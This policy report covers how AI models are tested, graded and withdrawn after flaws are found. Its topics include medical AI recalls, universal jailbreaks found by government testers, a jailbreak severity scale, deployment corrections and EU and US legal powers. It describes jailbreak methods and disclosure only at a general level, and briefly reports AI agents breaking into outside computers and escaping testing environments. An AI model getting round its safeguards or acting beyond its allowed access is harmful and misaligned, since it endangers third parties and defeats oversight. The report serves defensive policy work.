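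The 60 devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43.4% of these came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Most of the recalls involved wrong diagnoses or measurements. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for medical specialty, type of company and whether clearance came before 2020. The interval suggests that the link is fairly solid, though its size is uncertain.

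The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. The researchers point out that they left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so the data would not include a faulty algorithm that a company quietly corrected.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and counted 43 that were recalled. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days, about 15 months. Their count differs from the first study's, probably because the teams matched devices to recall records differently and stopped at different dates. The two studies covered largely the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

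| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The large gap in these raw figures between devices with and without clinical testing shrinks once the researchers account for other device features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not, and the ranges around the two estimates overlap heavily. Whether the device included hardware mattered much more. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software and hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone.

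The most frequently reported problems with the recalled devices involved how people used them, including failures to use the software as the manufacturer expected. A laboratory may test such a device thoroughly for its intended use and still learn little about what happens in a busy clinic.

### How long AI models resist official testers

The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shortly before its release in April 2026 and found a universal jailbreak for requests related to hacking. According to OpenAI, finding it took six hours of expert work, and it succeeded on every malicious request the company had supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times. The institute could not verify that the final version worked, because the copy it received was misconfigured.

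So the best-informed outside testers had not confirmed the safeguards that customers got. However, OpenAI reports that other outside experts also tested GPT-5.5, and that the launch version blocked every severe hacking jailbreak OpenAI had verified from their work.

GPT-5.5 was not unusually weak. The AI Security Institute also needed only hours to find a basic jailbreak of Fable 5. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent, states that the institute found universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's next model in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reportedly reproduced those attacks and blocked them. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a wider range of models and reports vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested.

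Jailbreaks have nevertheless become harder to find. The report describes two models released six months apart, and experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours, which is probably the same comparison. The talk also shows that the time needed depends heavily on the subject. Testers took about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. An approval based on the biological tests alone would greatly overstate the model's security.

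These times are a rough guide to what criminals could do. The testers are specialists, and developers sometimes give them help that attackers wouldn't have. For earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes and models without some of their guardrails, and switched off certain protections so testers could examine the others separately. But attackers can keep trying for months after release, while the testers have to stop before launch.

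Developers do not promise that their models will resist every jailbreak, as Anthropic's launch warning about Fable 5 showed. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it aims to make forbidden hacking "more difficult, uncertain, and detectable". It concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new trick for each one would soon find it too much work. This argument is reasonable for long attacks, but a single answer could still be dangerous if it contained the one thing an attacker was missing.

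CNAS thinks complete resistance to jailbreaks is impossible in principle. A model learns which requests to refuse from examples, and no set of examples can teach it to judge every possible request correctly. Resistance can still improve a lot in practice. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of hacking-related jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only refusals by the model itself, and separate classifiers may stop some of the remaining attempts.

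### Whether certification is worth having

There is some evidence that certification has value, even though about 80 evaluations can miss the same flaw. Janovsky and colleagues, who are severe critics of the system, found that products certified at higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. The correlation was −0.28 (a value of −1 would mean that severity always fell as the level rose). Stricter requirements for independent testing, test coverage and vulnerability assessment each showed a similar or slightly stronger link. The number of vulnerabilities was almost unrelated to the level. Demanding evaluations seem to help with the worst flaws but do little about the rest.

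This is only a correlation, and companies that pay for the most demanding evaluations may build safer products anyway. The same doubt applies to medical devices with clinical studies. Vendors also choose and pay the laboratories, which gives the laboratories a reason to be lenient.

The tests of GPT-5.5 are more direct evidence, because we can follow individual flaws. Outside testers found jailbreaks before release, and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. Without those changes, some of the jailbreaks would have been available to the public on the first day. Such testing is useful, but passing it is weak evidence that nobody will find other flaws.

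### What a certificate should record

Some approved products will turn out to be flawed, so issuers should write certificates in a way that lets someone later withdraw exactly the right approvals. The warnings about ROCA show why. In June 2017, more than two months before Estonia learned of the problem, an affected Austrian provider's incident report went to all EU member states. It named two card products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Janovsky and colleagues followed the references from those two products and found more than 100 related certificates, but not Estonia's, because its cards used a different chip with the same flawed library.

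Estonia could have found its cards in minutes if every certificate had listed the exact version of each component in a machine-searchable form. Janovsky and colleagues recommend something close to this, along with a unique identifier for each certificate and a clearer description of which parts the evaluators examined. For an AI model, the equivalent would be hashes of the weights and the name and version of any model it was derived from.

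The settings matter just as much for an AI model. A certificate for GPT-5.5 that named only the model would cover the version the UK institute broke, the faulty copy it received afterwards and the one OpenAI released. The certificate would also need to identify the safety classifiers and access rules so that the issuer could withdraw approval from one combination without affecting the others.

A certificate should also state what the evaluators tried, how long they spent, what access they had and what they left out. Laboratories usually keep these details confidential, so when a new attack appears, outsiders can't tell whether the original tests would have caught it. Publishing every detail of a jailbreak test would help attackers, but the hours spent and the subjects covered are fairly safe to disclose.

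Finally, a certificate needs an end date. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies further evidence. Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's coauthors, said in a news release quoted by Optometry Times (2025) that regulators should either require proper human studies first or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work". If an approval ends early, Janovsky and colleagues want the certification body to publish the reason. The vendor also knows the reason but may prefer not to tell customers who still use the product.

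## Judging how serious a flaw is and choosing a response

A developer that withdrew a model over every known jailbreak would soon have no models to offer. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. The developer or a government agency therefore has to triage flaws, separating those that justify taking a model offline from those that need only a routine patch. To do this, it reproduces each reported flaw, compares it with what attackers can already do, grades it and chooses a response.

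### Getting a report to someone who can act on it

Many reports never reach the right people. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers need the company's acceptance and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them from publishing a finding without consent, even after the company has fixed the problem. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

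Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes or have no such programme. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users complain about an answer but not explain the method that produced it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work with people who look for jailbreaks (Gleave runs the testing nonprofit FAR.AI), so they have an interest in better treatment for those who report them, but the exclusions they describe are in the companies' own rules.

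Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a hacking-related jailbreak through HackerOne, a platform for security reports, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. However, the programme doesn't pay. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has itself warned that someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market if legitimate channels don't pay well.

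Developers may also have a legal reason to ignore reports. If a company records that its model is dangerous and someone later sues, the record could help prove negligence. An independent clearinghouse would make reports harder to ignore. The CERT Coordination Center has done this job for ordinary software since 1988. It takes in reports, arranges fixes among all the affected companies and keeps the details confidential for a limited time. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI to the same center, but developers can still choose not to engage. Some developers already share jailbreaks privately under an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*.

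### Reproducing the flaw

Testers who receive a report of a jailbreak first have to check whether the jailbreak works reliably and whether its output is usable, because a model can write code that looks like a working attack but does nothing. Testers also need to try variations, since the person who reported the flaw may have stopped after a few results.

CNAS wants two US agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, to run a standing process for assessing reported flaws. They would reproduce each reported attack and its variants, try them on models from other companies, assess the risk and decide when it would be safe to tell the public about the attack. CNAS also proposes monthly meetings with developers, so that officials would already know whether attackers or defenders had the advantage when a new report came in.

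The next thing to establish is what kind of request the jailbreak unlocks. Anthropic divides hacking-related requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, which help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and writing code that exploits a vulnerability. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic intends to block it until it has a better way to limit access to them.
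- Low-risk dual uses, including finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large share as a precaution.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches. Any block here is probably a mistake.

A jailbreak that produces ransomware is more serious than one that gets help with debugging, because it defeats the main purpose of the safeguards, whereas Anthropic never meant them to block debugging.

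### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026 Anthropic published a first draft of the severity scale it was preparing with other companies, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies use to rate flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

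Testers score a jailbreak on four axes. Two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models offer the same help | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
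| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The jailbreak works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. Capability gain depends on hacking skill. A jailbreak that helps only novices scores lower than one that helps experts. Unreliable output also lowers the score, because the attacker then needs expert judgement to pick out what works. Ease of weaponization depends on skill in using language models, and testers score it as if the attacker already knew the technique. A jailbreak could therefore help experts a great deal and still be very awkward to use.

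Testers add up the four scores, and the total determines the level. But if the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is.

The graders can raise the computed level but not lower it. Anthropic says they might raise it, for example, when a narrow or unreliable jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous result, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software. They might also raise it when the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or when the jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with another unfixed flaw.

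This rule stops a company from arguing a grade down after the calculation, but the company can still give low scores on the separate axes. The capability gain score matters most, since a zero there cancels the other scores. A grade can also go out of date. If someone leaks a secret jailbreak, its discoverability score should rise, even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

### One jailbreak at two dates

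Anthropic illustrates the effect of time with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in widely used logging software. The vulnerability became public in December 2021. In the example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool or model can. The jailbreak gets a more severe grade because the capability gain is large.

In the present-day part of the example, a jailbreak gets a current model to find the same vulnerability, but everyone knows about it and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The model has done essentially the same thing in both cases, and only the baseline (what attackers could do without the model) has changed.

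By this reasoning, the results in Amazon's Fable 5 report would probably get CJS-0, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could reproduce them. Anthropic drafted the scale weeks after a damaging dispute about exactly this point, though that doesn't make the scale wrong.

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed another CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria resemble three of Anthropic's axes, but it is unclear whether the new system is meant to replace CJS. No government is publicly known to use either system to decide when to restrict a model. US officials gave Anthropic feedback on its work, but it is unknown whether the White House's unpublished testing framework includes a way to grade jailbreaks.

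### The CNAS proposal

CNAS had suggested four axes of its own for judging a jailbreak's seriousness on June 26, while Fable 5 was still suspended. Universality is whether the jailbreak works for a single prompt, many prompts in one field or prompts across several fields. Depth is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. The unlocks axis covers how dangerous the resulting content is, and diffusion is how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique.

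| CNAS | Closest part of CJS |
|---|---|
| Universality | Breadth, but CNAS also counts fields other than hacking |
| Depth | No direct equivalent |
| Unlocks | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

The main addition is depth, which separates a jailbreak that fails after one answer from one that lasts through a whole attack. Scoring depth separately would show when a technique works on many kinds of single question but breaks down in a long task. Testers using CJS might consider depth when they score breadth, because a broader technique is more likely to cover every step, but a combined score could hide this difference.

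CNAS doesn't assign numbers or explain how to combine its four axes, so two officials could give a jailbreak the same ratings on all four and still disagree about whether it justified a shutdown. CJS gives them a single level, but its draft doesn't link that level to a particular response either. The more important difference between CNAS and Anthropic is that CNAS wants the government to make the assessment.

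### Objections to the scale

Developers have a reason to grade flaws in their own models leniently, because they advertise how well the models withstand outside testing and a high grade for a jailbreak is bad publicity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that developers grade reports by their own, often unpublished, standards, and that a flaw one company takes very seriously may get little attention from another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found related gaps in company safety frameworks, which sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

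Publishing a scale helps because outside experts can then dispute particular scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS for this reason, but they also propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the case in published statistics. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent organization to own the scale, and favours OWASP, a nonprofit that maintains widely used lists of security risks. (The article's author is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project for AI.) Either arrangement would be more credible than a company grading itself. A government can also be independent of the developer, but in June US officials ordered a shutdown without publishing the evaluation behind it.

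The moving baseline is a harder problem. Suppose five companies each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each model has a jailbreak that unlocks it. Each company can correctly say that its own jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, because they can get the same ability from the other four models. All five flaws get CJS-0, so no company has much reason to fix its own, even though attackers would lose the ability if all five did.

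The argument for a moving baseline is that it measures what a company can change on its own. Taking one model offline does little to stop attackers who can switch to another, and it deprives defenders of a useful tool. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the same dilemma in decisions about releasing models. A fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, but a moving one could lead to gradual "risk creep". The report leaves the question open.

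Graders would solve part of the problem by counting only what other models do when their safeguards are working. If they also count what jailbroken models can do, the developer with the weakest safeguards sets the baseline for everyone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which covers FAR.AI's tests of four leading models, shows that safeguards differ greatly in strength. But an attacker can use a jailbroken rival just as well as an unprotected one, so leaving out jailbroken models would make the grade a poorer measure of the immediate danger.

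CJS also applies only to hacking. It has no level for a jailbreak that yields help with a biological weapon or for a flaw that lets outsiders manipulate a hospital's patient summaries. Its axes could probably be adapted to biology, with different experts judging the capability gain. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, still in draft, covers more kinds of flaw, including poisoned training data and agents that act against their instructions. A US policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Those levels would apply to whole models, so officials would still need a way to grade individual flaws.

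Finally, a severity grade leaves out where people use the model. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can control a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. US federal agencies had a similar problem with software flaws. For years they set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has now replaced that policy with a method that considers such circumstances. Users of a model could adjust its developer's grade to their own situation, but Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never adjusted CVSS scores.

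### From limits on users to shutdown

Shutting a model down is one of many possible responses. The idea of a graded range comes from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which adapted cybersecurity methods for handling incidents. It describes five groups of measures that a developer can combine. All of them require the developer to control access to the model, so they suit only hosted models.

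The developer can limit who uses the model by blocking particular people or admitting only approved ones. The return of Mythos 5 to approved American organizations in June 2026 was one such limit. This approach works well when the developer knows who is misusing the model, and everyone else can keep using it. It works badly for people who reach the model through another company's product. An approved list can also fail if attackers break into approved users' accounts. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company decides for this reason not to keep its model available to trusted customers.

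**Limits on frequency.** A cap on prompts, automated calls or users slows harms that depend on volume, such as a flood of misinformation. In another hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly limit and then learns that people are using its model to run a political destabilization campaign. It restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. A cap does very little if a single answer is dangerous. There is no prominent public case of a developer relying on one to contain a jailbreak.

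**Limits on capabilities.** The developer can filter the model's output, reduce how much text it can consider at once, stop customers from training it further or restrict how far it acts without supervision. Such limits have been the usual response to jailbreaks since 2023, including those of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Customers keep the model, but it refuses more harmless requests. The developer can also train the model to avoid dangerous answers, but O'Brien and colleagues caution that the common method doesn't remove the underlying ability to give them. A later jailbreak might bring those answers back.

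**Limits on uses.** Some models are dangerous only in certain settings, so a developer can forbid high-stakes applications or stop the model from browsing the web and operating other software. A hospital might have to stop using a model for patient summaries, while its clerks could still use it to write letters. A ban will have little effect unless the developer knows what its customers are doing. Anthropic's block on penetration testing with Fable 5 is a related measure, but classifiers enforce it and Anthropic did not introduce it in response to a particular flaw.

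In a **shutdown**, the most drastic response, the developer withdraws the model from the market, cuts power to the computers running it or destroys it. This is the surest way to stop misuse of a hosted model, but also the most disruptive for customers. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to shut down a model once customers had built products on it. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the best-known shutdown since, is weak evidence for or against this, because the government forced it and the models had been out for only three days.

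CNAS adds a measure that requires no action on the model. If a jailbreak exposes a particular kind of system to attack, the government can help the owners of those systems strengthen their defences. This makes most sense when attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but it is slow.

Much of the work for any response has to happen before an incident. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to decide in advance what would trigger each measure and who can order it, to write the measures into customers' contracts, and to arrange a fallback for customers. Some restrictions might start automatically if a failure could spread before people have time to meet. A person would still need to handle the cases the automatic rules miss.

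### A false alarm or a week's delay

An invented example shows how a developer might choose between these responses. A company runs a hosted coding model for 200,000 business users and receives a credible report of a serious jailbreak. Checking the report will take a week. If the company suspends the model for that week, users can switch to a weaker one but will still lose an average of $50 worth of work each, for a total of $10 million.

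If the jailbreak is real and the model stays online, the company estimates a 2% chance that someone will use it that week in a major attack, causing $5 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million. Suspending over a false alarm would cost $10 million, so the company should suspend if it thinks the report has more than a 10% chance of being right. It puts the chance at 20%, which makes the expected cost of waiting $20 million, twice the cost of suspending.

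All of these numbers are uncertain, but the decision depends on the expected harm, which is much harder to estimate than the rest. The users' losses might be anywhere from $5 million to $20 million, and the chance that the report is right might be 10% or 40%. Changing either one alone within its range never makes waiting cheaper, though at the extreme the two options cost the same. The chance of a major attack, however, could be 0.1% or 10%, and the damage $1 billion or $10 billion, so the expected loss from a real flaw could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion.

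The company could also add a stricter filter. Suppose the filter prevents 90% of the expected harm and costs users $1 million in wrongly refused requests. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, still assuming a 20% chance that the jailbreak is real.

| Expected harm in a week if the flaw is real | Wait | Stricter filter | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.2 million | $1.02 million | $10 million |
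| $100 million | $20 million | $3 million | $10 million |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $21 million | $10 million |

Each choice is the cheapest in one row. In the middle row, suspending looked right only until the filter became available. Only the harm that the company can prevent matters to the decision. If attackers could do 90% of the same damage with other models, suspension in the middle row would prevent an expected $2 million of harm and cost $10 million. The decision therefore depends heavily on the capability gain, so testers should compare the model with its rivals early.

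The result also depends on how long the suspension lasts. If testers could settle the question in a day, a false alarm would cost about $1.4 million instead of $10 million, and a precautionary suspension would be much easier to justify. But a suspension can outlast the investigation. Fable 5 was offline for about two and a half weeks, which would cost $25 million in this example, more than the expected cost of waiting in the middle row.

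The calculation counts everyone's losses equally, but a company might not. The $10 million loss falls on its own customers, who may leave, while most of the damage from an attack would fall on strangers. If the company gave strangers' losses only a tenth of their weight, waiting would seem to cost $2 million, so the company would keep the model online.

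## Who can order a model withdrawn, and under what law

A developer can take its own model offline at any time, but it may not want to, especially if other people would suffer most of the damage. A government then needs legal power to force it to. The European Commission has had an explicit power to do so since August 2, 2026, but is not publicly known to have used it to restrict any model. The US government forced two models offline in June 2026 under export laws that may not cover hosted models. US state laws on advanced AI mostly require plans and reports.

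### The European Union's power over general-purpose models

Article 93 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission enforces it through its AI Office instead of leaving the job to national regulators. The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, according to the Commission's own explanation, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If those talks fail, there is a formal process of up to five steps, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes in detail.

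1. The AI Office demands documents under Article 91, such as the provider's technical documentation and reports on the model.
2. If the documents do not settle the matter, or an official panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. (A systemic risk is, roughly, a danger from the most capable models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU.)
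3. The office may open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can explain its safeguards and propose fixes.
4. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. EU competition law has a similar procedure.
5. Otherwise the Commission can request measures under Article 93. It can ask the provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

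The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The structured dialogue is optional in the current text of Article 93 of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's website. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model doesn't repeat this condition, so the request only has to meet the general test of being "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article allows the Commission to recall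 a model with less formal evidence than it needs to order a fix. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for such a drastic measure.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it gets no grace period.

If the Commission received a report like Amazon's today, it could use the fourth step to settle the case without a shutdown. Anthropic made promises to the US government to end the suspension, and the Commission could make commitments like these binding. Under Article 93, a provider could offer them before any suspension, and the model would stay online throughout. This would be much better than a suspension if the flaw was minor, but much worse if attackers were already using it.

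### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The requests went to more than 30 providers, most of which had not been talking to the office informally. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help someone whose report a developer has ignored.

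On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, in this case AI agents breaking into outside organizations' computers during tests.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that by October the office had sent both companies requests about such cases, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In early December Bloomberg reported that the office might open formal proceedings against both that month, though Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) adds that the decision could slip into January. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's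 *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

The two companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, probably because many of its duties concern models already on the market. This question would not arise for a jailbreak of a released model.

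A full Article 93 case would probably take months. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under it, against X, within months of the rules taking effect, but no early case produced a fine in the first year. The AI Office also has fewer staff. Christoph cites a report in which the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models and judged the projected numbers inadequate.

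### High-risk systems and their certificates

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Under Article 20, the provider has to act first. If it has reason to think its system breaks the rules, it must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and tell distributors and professional users. If the system also endangers people, the provider must notify the authorities and the body that certified it.

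If the provider does too little, a national market surveillance authority, the kind of agency that already polices unsafe toys and machines, can evaluate the system under Article 79 and order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall it, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the provider doesn't comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. Other countries and the Commission then normally have three months to object.

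Under Article 82, the authority can order a company to remove the danger posed by a system even if the system meets every requirement. This is useful when someone finds a flaw in a properly approved system, because the authority does not have to prove that the approval was a mistake.

The notified body that certified the system has a narrower power. Under Article 44, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The response must be proportionate, and the provider can appeal. A new way of attacking an unchanged system could be enough to put it out of compliance, because the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Certificates expire after four or five years, depending on the type of system.

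However, many high-risk systems will never have a certificate. The Act lets providers assess their own systems for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, including recruitment. Outside assessment is mainly required for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need it under other laws. If recruitment software proves easy to manipulate, there is no certificate to suspend, so the market surveillance authority has to deal with the problem.

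Nobody can yet use these powers against most of the systems they are meant for. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's own list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Those other laws still apply, so regulators can already recall a dangerous medical device that contains AI.

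### The letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The United States has no equivalent of Article 93. The Commerce Department instead used an "is informed" letter, which Anthropic received on June 12, to impose a licence requirement specific to the company. The department can send such letters confidentially and without public consultation. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg made this one public on June 16.

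The letter covered exporting or transferring either model, as well as releasing it to a foreign person. The legal definition of a foreign person excludes lawful residents of the United States, so Anthropic would have needed to know its users' immigration status as well as their citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that a customer might also make an unlicensed export if its internal tools passed a foreign employee's requests to a controlled model.

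In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security. That provision mentions informing a person that they need a licence, so it supports the letter's form more clearly than its content. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia will get the item.

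Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation applies to particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners everywhere, including employees of friendly governments and companies. Mayer Brown calls this use of the regulation unprecedented.

### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

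Fable 5's weights stayed on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. A user in Canada sent a question and received an answer, but never got a copy of the model. The licence requirement covers this exchange only if the user's access counts as an export or as a "release" of controlled technology.

The department's past guidance suggests that it doesn't. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department said that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access to a technology does not amount to a release. The rules on software support the same conclusion. Giving a foreign national in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but giving them the compiled version does not, even though a determined engineer might reverse-engineer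 it.

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department explicit authority over remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that lawmakers think the department lacks this authority. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, since legislators sometimes propose laws to confirm an existing power.

The department's best argument is based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can transfer much of what makes a model valuable, the difference between using the model and receiving it is less clear. But most users of Fable 5 were not distilling it, and the department has not treated the mere possibility of copying as a release.

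Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom Harvard Law Review cites, has raised another possibility, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary for developing an item the export rules already cover. This avoids the question of whether the user received anything, because they plainly received the answer. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous answers or the controlled items they might help develop.

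The department could have tried to add the models to its public list of controlled items, which would have given other developers a rule to follow. An earlier rule controlled model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category on the list with published technical thresholds. The government could also have considered economic sanctions, but the main sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify.

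Under the existing rules, the case against treating access as an export looks stronger, but a court might still defer to the government on national security. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have little left to decide.

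The law is much clearer about the weights themselves. Sending secret weights to a foreign company is probably an export. Weights that anyone can download are usually exempt from the export rules as published software. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far not been subject to export restrictions, partly because nobody can contain them once published.

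### Executive Order 14409 and the claim of de facto licensing

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the letter, set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any compulsory licence. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

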